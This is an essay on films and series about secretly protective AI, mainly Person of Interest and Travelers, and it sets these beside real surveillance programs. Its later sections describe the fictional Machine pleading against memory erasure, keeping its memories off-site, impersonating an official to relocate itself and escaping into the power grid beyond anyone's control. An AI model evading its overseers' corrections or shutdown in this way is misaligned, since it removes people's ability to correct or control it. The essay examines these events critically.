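# Hidden protective AI in film and television: Person of Interest, Travelers and pre-crime stories

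## The stories and the question they share

A few films and television series are about an artificial intelligence (AI) that secretly watches people to protect them. The fullest treatment is *Person of Interest*, an American crime drama that ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. In *Travelers*, a Canadian-American series that ran from 2016 to 2018, the protecting AI exists in the distant future and acts on the present from there. The best-known screen AIs are different. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a survey of films about AI, begins with Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator* that starts a nuclear war when people try to unplug it, and then discusses HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew. HAL's plans may be hidden, but the astronauts know that HAL is there. In the stories about hidden protectors, most people never learn that the AI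 exists, including some whose lives it saves.

Anyone who means to watch either series first should know that both plots appear here in full, endings included.

### Person of Interest

Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire programmer, built the Machine for the United States government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Machine uses surveillance video and electronic communications to predict planned killings. It sends the government threats to national security, which are classed as "relevant", while the government ignores "irrelevant" threats to ordinary individuals. Finch acts on the irrelevant threats. For each one, the Machine gives him the social security number of someone who will soon be either a victim or a perpetrator, without indicating which. He hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former soldier and CIA operative who is presumed dead, and together they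 investigate the person until they understand the danger and can try to stop it. Two New York detectives become their allies: Joss Carter (Taraji P. Henson), who starts out hunting Reese, and Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman), a corrupt officer whom Reese blackmails into helping. Root (Amy Acker), a hacker who kidnaps Finch to get at the Machine and ends up on its side, joins them later, as does Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi), a government assassin who had worked on relevant numbers without knowing where they came from.

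The series ran for five seasons and 103 episodes, from September 22, 2011 to June 21, 2016. Its creator, Jonathan Nolan, and his fellow executive producer Greg Plageman began with a familiar CBS format, a new crime every week. Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television* says the Machine begins to seem like more than a plot device at the end of the first season, when Finch is kidnapped and it passes information to Reese through a pay phone and scraps of recorded speech. Midway through the third season, a second AI, Samaritan, comes online with the same powers but without Finch's limits, and from then on the weekly rescues run alongside a secret war between the two. Nolan had planned this direction from the start. In Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, he recalled that someone asked early in development whether viewers needed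 to hear about a machine at all, and that Plageman insisted the series was about AI. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) ranks it as the fifth most watched show in America in the 2012–13 season. About 13 million people saw the first episode and about 6.5 million the last, but Fisher (2026), in *Person Of Interest*, attributes the cancellation more to ownership than to ratings. CBS had to split the profits with Warner Bros., and according to Les Moonves, who then ran the network, the series only broke even.

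### Travelers

*Travelers* begins hundreds of years from now, when the last surviving humans have found a way to send a person's consciousness back in time into the body of someone living in the twenty-first century, according to the press release *Netflix's Travelers, Starring Eric McCormack and Created and Written By Brad Wright* (2016). An AI known as the Director sends these travelers on missions meant to keep civilization from collapsing. Each one takes over a host, a present-day person who, according to historical records, was about to die. The host's mind is permanently lost, and the traveler takes on the host's job, family and debts as a cover. The story follows a team of five, whose leader lives as Grant MacLaren (Eric McCormack), a married FBI agent. The medic becomes Marcy, a young woman with an intellectual disability, and the engineer becomes Trevor, a high-school quarterback.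 The tactician becomes Carly, a single mother with a violent former partner, and the historian becomes Philip, who is addicted to heroin. Brad Wright, a co-creator of *Stargate SG-1*, made 34 episodes over three seasons. The Canadian channel Showcase began broadcasting the series on October 17, 2016, and Netflix carried it abroad from that December. Netflix released the third season on its own on December 14, 2018, and TheWrap (2019) reported the cancellation the following February.

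Both series resemble pre-crime films, in which the authorities act against people over crimes that are forecast but not yet committed. The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest* likened the early *Person of Interest* to the most famous of these films, *Minority Report*.

### Guardianship and control

Nolan and Wright both started from the records that people leave behind without much thought. Nolan told Semafor that he developed his idea while writing *The Dark Knight*, the 2008 film in which Batman turns mobile phones into a vast surveillance system to find the Joker. Morgan Freeman's character says "This is too much power" and destroys the system. Wright told the website TV Show Patrol that he had been thinking about social media, where people put out a version of themselves that may not be accurate, and about what a later age would make of it. A system that relies on such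 records can watch people without their cooperation or knowledge.

That leaves room for two quite different things. **Covert guardianship** is secret protection from harm that leaves people to choose their own aims. **Covert control** is secret steering of people toward aims that the system or its operators have chosen. Both can use the same cameras and the same forecasts, and a single intervention, seen from outside, may fit either description. Four questions help to tell them apart:

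1. Does anyone know the system exists?
2. Can the people it protects refuse?
3. Can anyone correct it or switch it off?
4. Does it only prevent harm, or does it choose how people should live?

A guardian and a controller differ, by definition, in who chooses the aims. It also matters whether people know about the AI, can refuse it and can correct it, because otherwise nobody can notice a guardian turning into a controller or do anything about it.

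In *Person of Interest*, only Finch, the people around him and a few officials know of the Machine. When *Travelers* opens, hardly anyone in the present except the travelers has heard of the Director. Nolan thinks such a secret would be easy to keep. He argued in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet* that people once saw the hand of a god in the weather and have since learned better, so they would be slow to suspect an invisible hand in their markets and politics. Faced with a conspiracy of that size, "we might refuse to believe." This is a screenwriter's guess, and it is open to doubt, since plenty of people believe in hidden hands without evidence. But their readiness to believe would not help much in exposing a real one, because a true alarm is hard to tell from the many false ones.

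The heroes of both series mean well, but the people they act on have limited power to refuse. In *Person of Interest*, a person whose number has come up can, in principle, tell Reese to go away, but cannot withdraw from the surveillance that produced the number. In *Travelers*, the hosts have no say. Wright's defense, in an interview with TV Show Patrol, is that the people who were supposed to die "did actually die", and the interviewer concludes that the travelers therefore kill no one. Even if that is right, the matter of consent remains, because nobody asked the real MacLaren or his wife whether a stranger could live with her under his name.

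The travelers' researchers chose Marcy partly because of her social media profile, which was made up, so a medic from the future arrives in a body with a damaged brain. Marcy's social worker, David, could easily have corrected the mistake, but he didn't know that anyone was reading the profile or that someone's life would depend on it.

Protecting people is hard to separate from controlling them, because someone has to decide what counts as harm. The two AIs of *Person of Interest* seem to have clearly different aims. The Machine, as Gizmodo puts it, gives out information about people only to save them, whereas Samaritan wants order and will rig elections to get it. But Finch's project is about killing, which is an easy case. If harm also included addiction, debt and marriages likely to end badly, a system that only prevented harm would be involved in most of what people do. The Director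 in *Travelers* is a difficult case from the start. Its purpose is to avert a disaster, which sounds like guardianship, but the scale of the disaster can justify an order about almost anything.

### The application that never arrived

An invented case shows why secrecy makes refusal and correction hard to judge. Dana, a nurse, applies for a job at a hospital in another city. A hidden system uses phone records and old messages to forecast that a former boyfriend who lives there will attack her if she moves. It diverts her application to the hospital's spam folder, so she gets no reply. Dana assumes the hospital did not want her, and she stays where she is and is unharmed.

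Dana could not refuse the system's help because she saw only an empty inbox and didn't know that help was being offered. If she had known, she might well have wanted to refuse. She might have thought the risk was small, or taken the job and asked the police for advice. A defender of the system could reply that she would have agreed. That may be true, but it is a guess by the party that overruled her, and only Dana could check it.

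Correction faces the same problem. Suppose the forecast was wrong because the boyfriend had moved abroad in the spring. Dana has heard this from a friend, but the system has no record of it. A warning letter would have exposed the mistake within a day. Without one, she doesn't know there is a mistake to report, and there is no office to report it to. The operators can't easily tell either, because their files show a predicted attack, an intervention and then no attack, just as they would if the forecast had been right. To tell the difference, they would have to leave some forecasts alone and wait, and few people would want to run that experiment with forecasts of violence. Finch's arrangement is better in this respect because a number only sends Reese to investigate, and he may discover that the danger is not what it seemed. Nobody investigates in Dana's case. An off switch would not help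 her much either, because someone needs a reason to press it, and the errors that would supply that reason stay hidden.

If there were no violent boyfriend, and the system had hidden the application because its operators wanted to keep nurses in Dana's town, that would be covert control rather than protection. Dana's inbox would look the same in both cases.

Secrecy has some advantages. If a man planning a murder knows which phone calls will give him away, he can stop making them, and he may also see a warning letter sent to his victim. One compromise would be to tell a few outsiders, such as a judge or an inspector, and give them the power to examine the forecasts and order changes. An inspector who called the boyfriend's old landlord might have caught the mistake. But Dana would still be unable to refuse, because she would not know there was anything to refuse.

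## What the Machine watches and how it sorts people

The system in Dana's case worked from phone records and old messages, while the Machine has nearly every trace that a person leaves in a modern city. In the first episode, Finch explains that after September 11 the government gave itself the power to read everyone's email and listen to everyone's phone, but it couldn't sort through so much material before the next attack. He built the Machine to do that.

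### From records to a forecast

The Machine gets much of its data through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States government. *The Machine*, a fan-written entry in the Person of Interest Wiki, also lists the databases of the international police organization Interpol, surveillance video, phone calls of every kind, GPS positions, electronic payments, emails and social media. A start-up screen in one episode lists the software that links this data to individuals, including facial recognition, voiceprint identification and gait analysis, which identifies people by how they walk.

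The series often shows New York through the Machine's cameras, with a white box around most people and a yellow box around those who know the Machine exists. In the first episode, the Machine picks up a woman in a park telling her partner that after three weeks "you could practically move in", and it labels the conversation as not relevant. Nearly everything it hears must be just as irrelevant, because it can find the few people planning a murder only by listening to everyone else too.

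The Machine detects crimes from signs of planning. Finch admits to Reese that he can't stop killings that happen in the heat of the moment, but people plan many crimes days or weeks ahead and leave a trail. A large cash withdrawal, a call to a stranger and a drive past somebody's house may each mean nothing alone. The Machine has to work out that they belong to one plan, and whose plan it is.

"Nothing to Hide" shows part of how the Machine assesses a man named Wayne Kruger, whom it scores both as a possible victim and as a possible killer. The victim score depends on factors such as who opposes him, how easily someone could find him and how well he could defend himself. The killer score depends on his motivation, predisposition and capability. Proximity counts toward both scores, which makes sense because a killer usually has to get near a victim, and proximity alone does not show which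 person is the killer. Business partners who hate each other and share an office would look like both possible killers and possible victims. According to the wiki, the Machine does reach a verdict, but Finch has arranged for it to release only the number.

### Relevant and irrelevant

Finch designed the Machine to prevent another September 11, but it also detected ordinary murders, so he taught it to keep relevant and irrelevant threats on separate lists. A threat is relevant if it involves massive loss of life, so domestic violence and a planned killing of one person by another are classed as irrelevant.

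When the Machine identifies a relevant threat, it slips a social security number into an NSA or FBI report, with no sign of where the number came from. The secret program that acts on these numbers is code-named Northern Lights. Its agents call their source "Research" and mostly assume it is a group of human analysts. This keeps the Machine hidden, but it also means that the agents who do the killing cannot question the evidence. Shaw and her partner, Michael Cole, kill an engineer on information from Research, and Cole later discovers that the man worked for the American government, not for terrorists. When he asks about it, their superiors send a team to kill them both.

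Agents can misread even an accurate relevant number. The Machine once flagged Owen Matthews because an assassin was going to crash the airliner he was on. The agents who received his number thought the danger was that he would testify and embarrass the country. Finch remarks that he built the Machine to prevent national tragedies, not embarrassments.

The Machine deletes the irrelevant list every night at midnight. Finch shows Reese what this means in a hotel room, where Reese wakes with one hand tied to the bed and hears a woman screaming next door. He cuts himself loose, bursts in and finds a tape recorder. The recording is three years old, and the woman's husband had killed her for the insurance money. Reese recognizes it as a government wiretap, so the government had recorded the murder and done nothing to prevent it.

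Still, the deletion has some merit. A government that kept every forecast about every citizen would have a file to use against almost anyone. Nolan raised this worry about real surveillance in an October 2013 interview with Smithsonian magazine, *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*. People might trust the current president with their old emails, he argued, but they can't know who will hold the office three presidents later. And a federal agency that acted on the irrelevant list would be policing private quarrels before anyone had broken the law. Finch's sorting protects the public from that, but it fails the few people for whom the forecast was the last chance of help.

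### Ingram's back door

Nathan Ingram (Brett Cullen), Finch's oldest friend and business partner, could not accept the loss of life. He handled their company's dealings with the government, which bought the Machine for one dollar. In a flashback that Fisher recounts, Finch speaks of the lives the Machine has saved, and Ingram corrects him, saying that it has saved "relevant" lives and that everyone is relevant to someone. Ingram also asks what they will do if the government misuses the Machine. Finch replies that they have to trust it, and that a back door (a hidden way in) could compromise it. His objection is serious, because anyone who discovered a back door made for Ingram could also use it.

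Ingram adds one anyway, a program called Contingency that gives him the irrelevant numbers before the Machine deletes them. He restarts the Machine to install it in the early hours before the handover in 2009, then tries to save people on his own. Years later, Reese opens a safe and finds photographs of the first of these people. One shows Jessica Arndt, whom Reese had loved and who dies before he meets Finch.

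Finch discovers the program on September 13, 2010. He tells Ingram that they should not play God, tries and fails to delete it, then suspends it. Thirteen days later, Ingram goes to a ferry terminal to tell a reporter about the Machine. A government assassin named Hersh has caught a terrorist who was planning to blow up the ferry with a van full of explosives. Hersh ties the man's hands to the steering wheel and leaves him in the van with the bomb. The explosion kills Ingram and badly injures Finch. That night Finch reopens the program and learns, as Fisher describes it, that Ingram's was the last irrelevant number the Machine had registered before Finch shut the program down.

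Ingram's place on the irrelevant list is strange by Finch's own definition, since a bomb at a ferry terminal threatens massive loss of life. But the government already knew about the bomb and had decided to use it, so sending officials Ingram's number would not have helped him. Sending them Shaw's and Cole's numbers would not have helped either, because the pair's own program had turned on them. Those numbers go to Finch and Reese. Whatever Finch intended, only the irrelevant list can still bring a person the government wants dead to the attention of somebody who might help.

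After Ingram's death, Finch keeps and rebuilds the back door. The Machine calls a payphone to reach him, and if he missed the call, nobody would come to help the person it concerned. It gives him coded book titles and authors' initials. He looks up the books in the abandoned library where he works and combines their catalog numbers to make a social security number.

In the first episode, Finch tells Reese a simpler story, that he built the back door himself. The Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot* notes the contradiction and suggests that Finch may have been protecting his privacy. The later version makes him less admirable and the arrangement more interesting, because he had decided whose lives counted and his friend could correct him only by going behind his back.

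### Diane Hansen's number

The first episode follows one irrelevant number. It belongs to Diane Hansen (Natalie Zea), an assistant district attorney with the best conviction record in her department. Finch doesn't know whether she will kill someone or be killed, or whether it will happen in a week or in five minutes.

Reese breaks into Hansen's apartment, copies her files, hides a camera and turns her phone into a microphone. The Machine has presumably seen most of this material already, but it sent only her number, so Reese has to invade her privacy a second time. He decides she is frightened and picks out two men who might want to hurt her: James Wheeler, a colleague she used to date, and Lawrence Pope, whom she is prosecuting for killing his friends in a drug deal. Hansen then visits Pope alone in jail, tells him she thinks he is innocent, asks whether his younger brother saw the real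 killers, and promises to protect them both. Reese is listening outside, and he and Finch conclude that she is an honest prosecutor in danger from the people who framed Pope. They are a gang of corrupt detectives led by a man named Stills, and Fusco is one of them.

They have the roles reversed, although the evidence fits their theory. A caller summons Hansen to a back street in Brooklyn. Reese follows her and takes aim as Stills and his men walk up behind her, but she turns around and scolds them for keeping her waiting. She is their leader, and she evidently visited the jail to find out what Pope knew and who else knew it. Wheeler has become suspicious, and she wants him dead that night. The transcript in the Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 1x01 “Pilot”* makes her role clear, as she threatens to take care of Stills "just like I took care of Pope."

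The gang captures Reese, but he escapes and reaches Wheeler's building in time to save Wheeler, his young son and a former convict whom the detectives were going to frame for the shooting. In court, Hansen asks for a recording of an emergency call and hears her own voice ordering the murder.

Finch had told Reese that his information was "incomplete, but it's never wrong." That was true of Hansen's number, since she was involved in a planned killing, but Reese mistook her for the intended victim. While he was protecting her, somebody stabbed Lawrence Pope to death in his cell, a killing for which she was responsible. If her number had come with the word "perpetrator", Pope might have lived. The arrangement did have one advantage over a system that tells its agents whom to shoot, because Reese kept watching long enough to find out that he was wrong.

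### Poindexter's program

Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that he based much of the Machine's mechanism on a real program, Total Information Awareness (TIA), and on the man behind it, Admiral John Poindexter. Poindexter was deputy national security adviser to President Reagan in 1983, when terrorists attacked American Marines in Beirut. According to the International Spy Museum's *Sneak Peak*, an introduction to Shane Harris's book *The Watchers* (2010), he came to believe that the warning signs of such attacks were already in the government's databases and set out to build a system to find them.

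After September 11, Poindexter tried again on a much larger scale at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Total Information Awareness (TIA) was to search records of purchases, travel, phone calls, medical treatment and much else for patterns that resembled preparations for an attack. One goal was to warn analysts within an hour of the evidence passing a set threshold. Poindexter's researchers also worked on protecting privacy. Under one plan, analysts would see the data without names and would need a court order to learn whose it was. The Machine does the reverse, giving Finch the identity and none of the data. Both designs are meant to keep users from browsing through private lives, but Finch answers to nobody, whereas a judge would have had some say under Poindexter's plan.

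The program was public, and its logo, an eye on top of a pyramid looking out over the globe, did not help its image. Late-night comedians mocked Poindexter and civil libertarians called the program Orwellian, according to the Associated Press' *‘Means of Control’ charts the disturbing rise of a secretive US surveillance* (2024). In September 2003 Congress ended the program's funding and ordered the office that ran it to close immediately. "The lights are out," Senator Ron Wyden said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

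The law that closed the TIA office, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), made an exception for tools that analyze foreign intelligence about terrorism, which were described in a classified annex. The government could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work that was wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not American citizens. David Sobel, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned in IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead—Long Live TIA* that closing the office would drive such data mining underground. Harris later reported that this had happened. According to his account in WNYC Studios' *The Watchers*, the NSA took the program apart, classified the pieces and dropped only the research on privacy, which was meant to address the concerns behind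 the public outcry that ended TIA.

In *Person of Interest*, the government turns to Finch's company after TIA and two other real programs have failed. Nolan has said that the writers consulted Harris "again and again", and Harris's book may have shaped Finch as well as the Machine. TIME's *How America Became a Surveillance State* remarked on Harris's sympathy for many of the men he wrote about, and Nolan calls Poindexter a "Promethean figure", a phrase that could also describe Finch. In *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, Emerson told Maass that Nolan and Plageman gave him a book about a huge surveillance system that the government had built and then put away. He does not name the book, but his description fits Harris's.

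### What Snowden confirmed

In June 2013, a month after the second season ended, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. They revealed PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained emails and other data from large American internet companies. Nolan remembered reacting with "a mixture of jubilation and horror," but he thought nobody who had been reading the newspapers carefully should have been surprised. William Binney, a former NSA official, had been warning in public for years that the agency was spying on Americans. The show's writers had taken such warnings seriously, so the series had been portraying mass surveillance for two seasons before Snowden's disclosures.

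But Snowden's documents on PRISM confirmed only the surveillance part of Finch's invention. PRISM gathered communications, and gathering them does not reveal who is about to commit a murder. Nolan made the same distinction in 2013, saying that to work out people's motives from their data, "you would need a machine at least as smart as a human being". As far as he knew, that was still science fiction.

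Real systems now do some of what the Machine does. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, cites reports that the American military's Maven system includes a language model that searches and summarizes intelligence reports, a job that once needed a human reader. Other systems already score individuals. An NSA program called SKYNET used the phone metadata of 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. In China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform connects identity cards with physical descriptions and looks for behavior that the authorities regard as a sign of instability. Software can therefore read records, connect them to a person and flag that person as suspicious. But none of these systems comes close to the Machine's list of strangers, which Finch can trust to name people who really are about to be involved in a murder. SKYNET estimated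 links to terrorism, which are much vaguer than a plan to kill someone this week, and the Chinese authorities sometimes act on uncertain probabilities.

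## The limits Finch built into the Machine

Finch told Ingram that they had to trust the government, but he built the Machine as if he trusted no one with it, including himself. Its users get only a number, and no one can search the data behind it. People decide what to do about each number. The Machine loses its memory every night, may not favor Finch and cannot speak freely. Most of these limits no longer hold by the end of the second season, partly because Finch planned for that and partly because the Machine found ways around them.

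### Nine digits

Finch gives Reese a practical reason for providing only a number. If anyone discovered the back door, Finch would lose it, so "nine digits, that's all we get", according to the transcript in the Person of Interest Wiki. Nine digits are easier to hide in a phone call than a file about a stranger.

Nolan's own reason was broader. He told Smithsonian magazine that some viewers had dismissed the number as a curiosity, and admitted that it was a good starting point for a drama. But he had also asked himself how someone could build such a system conscientiously and stop its owners from using it to eliminate political rivals or sort Americans by their opinions. The simplest solution seemed to be a **black box**, a system that gives users answers but doesn't let them see its data or reasoning. He compared it to Gmail, which at the time scanned messages to choose advertisements. People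 put up with this, he said, "because we are promised that a human will never read our emails."

The comparison explains the design's appeal, but Gmail's users chose the service and can leave, while nobody signed up for the Machine. If Gmail's software misjudges its users, they see an advertisement for something they don't want. The Machine's answer goes to a stranger, who then intrudes in the way Gmail's promise rules out, as Reese did when he went through Diane Hansen's files and listened to her phone. Still, the black box keeps human readers away from nearly all of New York's eight million people, which is a considerable benefit.

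Hansen's case showed how dangerous it can be that the Machine doesn't identify perpetrators, but a label would not have helped in "'Til Death". The Machine gives Finch the numbers of a married couple who own a publishing house and have each hired someone to kill the other. Reese kidnaps them both for their own safety and fights off the killers while Finch tries to repair the marriage. Calling the husband a victim and the wife a perpetrator would have been accurate but misleading, because each was both.

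### No way to search

Finch gave the Machine no remote access because he feared that a hacker would use it to take control. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, someone who wants to alter the Machine must reach its hardware, except during a cyberattack, when it can accept changes. It repairs and updates itself. The officials who own it therefore can't type in a journalist's name and read her messages, and neither can Finch. TV Obsessive says he cut himself off too because he thought nobody should have that much power.

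A sealed system may break down, and then somebody has to get in, so Finch built in an emergency call. After a catastrophic crash, the Machine rings a particular payphone in the New York Public Library and gives whoever answers full access to its data for 24 hours. Root calls this "God Mode". Fisher calls the plan stupid, since it relied on nobody finding out about the call and on Finch reaching the phone in time. Finch had not even told Reese. If Finch had died, a passerby could have answered and had access to everyone's secrets for a day.

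Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company run by a former British spy named John Greer, finds out and releases a virus that floods the Machine with false data so that it will crash and make the call. Finch took care to keep presidents and generals out, but Greer only needs to reach the telephone first to get in.

### No favors for Finch

In a flashback to 2003, Finch tests the Machine by having it help him at blackjack. It does badly at first, then wins hand after hand. Finch deliberately loses the money because keeping it seems wrong. As he walks away, the Machine texts him "Stay", the blackjack term for taking no more cards, and he stops just before a car would have hit him. The driver dies in the crash. Finch scolds the Machine, telling it that it should protect everyone, not only him.

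Finch had good reason to be alarmed. Within a day, the Machine had offered him easy money and constant protection, and a less scrupulous owner would have accepted both. His lessons about the equal worth of people were meant to stop it from favoring him.

The rule makes it hard for Finch's friends to help him. When Root kidnaps Finch at the end of the first season, Reese asks the Machine for help and gets the number of Leon Tao, an accountant. Reese assumes that Tao is involved in the kidnapping, but Tao is just the next person in danger, because he stole from a white supremacist gang. The Machine gives Reese a clue only after he threatens to quit.

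A year later, Root has Finch again, and the Machine twice diverts Reese from searching for him to save other people. Reese frees a prisoner whom two gang members are about to kill in a storage unit, then stops a jilted man from shooting a newly married couple at a church. He reaches Root as she is driving off with Finch. By then a government sniper has killed Lawrence Szilard, an engineer she was questioning. Reese might have saved Szilard if he had come sooner, but then the couple would probably have died. The Machine treated Finch as one of several people who needed help, as he had asked it to.

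The Machine was never entirely impartial. It arranged for Finch to meet Grace Hendricks, an artist it judged to be a good match for him, and they became engaged. Before proposing, he locked up both their phones and moved farther from a camera to keep the Machine from watching.

### The nightly erasure

Finch explains the Machine's attachment to him by saying that it has "imprinted" on him, as a child does on a parent. In a 2006 flashback in "B.S.O.D.", the first episode of the fifth season, he decides to end the attachment. The Machine has reminded him of the twenty-fifth anniversary of his father's death, and he begins to worry about what such an intelligence might do if it came to see people as a threat. He writes a command that deletes its memories every midnight. It restarts 1.618 seconds later with its basic code and the relevant numbers.

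Ingram thinks this is cruel and says memories make us who we are. Finch replies that letting the Machine grow beyond what he coded would be an "existential risk humanity cannot afford." The Machine discovers the command and pleads with Finch not to use it. He uses it anyway, then begs the Machine to say something. It says hello and asks whether he is its administrator.

This limit restrains the Machine itself, while the others discussed so far mostly restrain people who might misuse it. If the Machine forgets each day's thoughts, it should be unable to form attachments or carry out a scheme of its own over several weeks. But Finch also expects it to notice murderers who plan for weeks, and a reader commenting on sunbunny's review asked how it could do that with a single day's data. Most likely, banks, phone companies and the NSA keep their records, so the Machine can reread them each morning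 and would lose only its own conclusions. That would make the job slower but not impossible, though the series never explains this.

### Ernest Thornhill

Decima's virus disrupts the numbers long before it causes a crash. They arrive late or not at all, and according to the wiki, four people die as a result, including a detective, Cal Beecher, and a doctor, Richard Nelson. By "Zero Day", the next-to-last episode of the second season, Finch has received no numbers for ten days. Then the Machine sends the number of Ernest Thornhill, a chief executive who is buying up payphone companies in New York.

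Finch, Reese, Root and Decima all search for Thornhill, and Root forces Finch to work with her by threatening Grace. None of them can find him. At his company, Finch and Root discover an office full of people typing meaningless strings of characters into computers. According to Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life*, the company hired them online and they don't know what the work is for, but it pays.

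Finch works out that Thornhill does not exist and that the office staff work for the Machine. Every night, before the deletion, the Machine prints its encrypted memories at the office, and the next day the staff type them back in. Root calls the company an "external hard drive". The Machine apparently bought the payphones to protect its means of reaching Finch, but the episode is vague enough that sunbunny had to ask readers what the point was. One suggested that the Machine wanted to keep the phone companies from removing them. Thornhill's name is a joke about Alfred Hitchcock's *North by Northwest*, written by Ernest Lehman, in which spies mistake a man called Thornhill for an agent who does not exist.

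The typists could not have entered everything. Another of the review's readers calculated that retyping one terabyte in a day would take about two million fast typists working around the clock, and the wiki gives the Machine's size as more than 1,300 terabytes. A hundred people typing at the same speed for eight hours would manage about 14 million characters, or roughly four or five copies of *War and Peace*. The Machine must therefore have chosen what to keep. Other readers compared it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes. Finch had wanted the Machine to start each day with no memory of its past, but it started with a short account of itself that it had written the night before.

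None of this broke the rule as Finch had coded it, because the deletion still ran every midnight and covered only the Machine's own memory. He had not considered that the Machine might rent an office to keep data elsewhere. The series doesn't explain where the Machine got the money to pay the staff. Finch might never have found out about the office if the Machine had not sent him Thornhill's number, since the black box hid its workings from him as well.

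### Without a voice

The coded phone calls protect the back door by giving an eavesdropper very little to go on. Because the Machine can only pass on a number, it also can't flatter, threaten or plead with the person who receives it. Finch doesn't mention this second advantage to Reese, though he has good reason to know how hard the Machine's pleading was to bear.

The silence also keeps the Machine from explaining itself when an explanation would save time or lives. It cannot tell Finch, for example, that it has a virus. Finch had restricted it to warnings about people in danger, but by the second season it was using those warnings to answer questions and ask for help. After Finch was kidnapped, it gave Reese the number of Hanna Frey, a Texas girl who had been missing since 1991. She was long dead, but she had been Root's childhood friend, so her number was a clue to where he should look.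 The Machine also gave the number of Thornhill, a man who had never existed.

After the crash, the Machine asks over the phone, "Can you hear me?" PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* interprets this as a demand that the characters and the audience recognize the Machine as a person. Later, Root becomes its **analog interface**, a human through whom it speaks and acts. It also displays whole sentences on screens. After Root's death, near the end of the series, it adopts her voice.

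### The decision that stays with people

The Machine forecasts, and people investigate and choose what to do. When Reese complains that he doesn't know what he has got into, Finch says, "I hired you to help me figure that out." This division of work is meant to keep anyone from being punished on a forecast alone, and it leaves room for judgments that Finch would not want to automate. In "Triggerman", for example, the number belongs to a mob enforcer, and Finch and Reese argue about whether they should save a ruthless killer. They try, and the enforcer gives his life for a woman he had orders to murder.

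Finch put limits on the Machine but almost none on Reese. When someone fatally poisons Dr. Nelson with a radioactive toxin, Nelson and Reese give the poisoner a dose of the same toxin, and no court hears of it. Leaving a decision to a human is a safeguard only if that human is accountable to somebody. Reese is accountable to Finch, who is legally dead and therefore hard to hold accountable himself.

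The Machine eventually starts making some of these decisions on its own. When the government's agents misread the number of Owen Matthews, the man whose airliner an assassin plans to crash, it chooses the mission itself and puts Reese on the plane without contacting Finch. The Machine is right to intervene, and the passengers survive.

### The empty vault

Finch designed the Machine to accept changes to its programming only when under attack, and he expected an attack one day. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: God Mode* (2024), a recap of the season finale, he therefore wrote a virus for the attackers to use and hid his own instructions inside it. The virus traveled on a laptop that turned up in China and eventually reached Decima, Greer's company. When Decima released the virus, it also freed the Machine. Finch tells Reese he realized too late that he had given the Machine to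 the wrong people, and that he could then protect it only by letting it protect itself.

Finch feels guilty about this. The CIA had sent Reese to China to recover the laptop, so Reese was on the other side of the world when Jessica was in danger at home. Finch apologizes to him for it.

When the Machine makes its emergency call, Finch splits the line so that Root and Reese each answer a payphone and get 24 hours of access to the Machine. Root then makes Finch take her to the Machine, which the government keeps at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. She sets off a radiation alarm to clear the building, but her access runs out before she can get the code to the vault, so she forces an engineer at gunpoint to open it. Inside, the Machine is gone, and a caretaker is sitting at a table in a huge room with some leftover wires.

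A caller had told the caretaker to move the Machine out one node at a time so that it never stopped working. The caretaker thought the caller was Special Counsel, the official in charge of the program, but Special Counsel knew nothing about it. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine had impersonated him, and the move took five weeks. If so, the move began well before the crash, while Decima was still waiting for the virus to finish its work. The Machine would also have needed to remember its plan for more than a day, so Thornhill's typists probably made the escape possible.

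The officials arrive, and Special Counsel offers Finch whatever he wants if he brings the Machine back or builds another. Finch refuses. He says the Machine controls itself now and will keep sending numbers if it wants to. Hersh then shoots the caretaker, his own men and Special Counsel on the orders of Special Counsel's superior, a woman known as Control. Several days later, a payphone rings near Finch and Reese, and Hersh reports that the government has a new number too.

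This is a better outcome than Decima answering the phone, but it removes the last way to correct the Machine. In the first episode, Finch told Reese that he had built the back door partly because an off switch might be useful. Now he does not know where the Machine is. It has moved into the national power grid, where Thornhill Utilities, another of the Machine's companies, maintains its equipment. The company forbids its staff to look inside the boxes they install, and one man who looks disappears.

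In the third season, Control captures Root and tortures her to get access to the Machine. In the dialogue recorded in TV Tropes' *Recap*, the Machine answers through Root that it no longer belongs to anyone and tells Control, "Do not question my judgment. Do not pursue me or my agents." Asked what it wants, it says, "To save you." A tyrant could give the same speech word for word, even if it is satisfying to see someone frighten a torturer. The main reason to believe the Machine is that it kept sending numbers when nobody could force it to.

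### Nobody can check the box

Finch's design prevents the abuse that worried Nolan. An official who wants a list of the president's critics cannot get it from the Machine. But keeping the source secret makes another abuse easier. Shaw and Cole killed the engineer Daniel Aquino on information from Research, and Reese later deduces that Aquino had helped to house the Machine. Control seems to have wanted him dead because of what he knew. Shaw's team had learned to trust Research completely and could not check its source, so Control could have a man killed by passing him off as one of Research's targets. An agent able to check where a number came from might have caught the lie.

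Even honest operators can't tell from a sealed system's silence whether it is working. During the ten days before Thornhill's number arrived, the silence might have meant that nobody in New York was planning a murder. Finch knew otherwise because people were dying. He had suspected the virus since an earlier three-day silence, but he could not open the Machine to look for it, and the evidence that it was getting worse came from late numbers and deaths.

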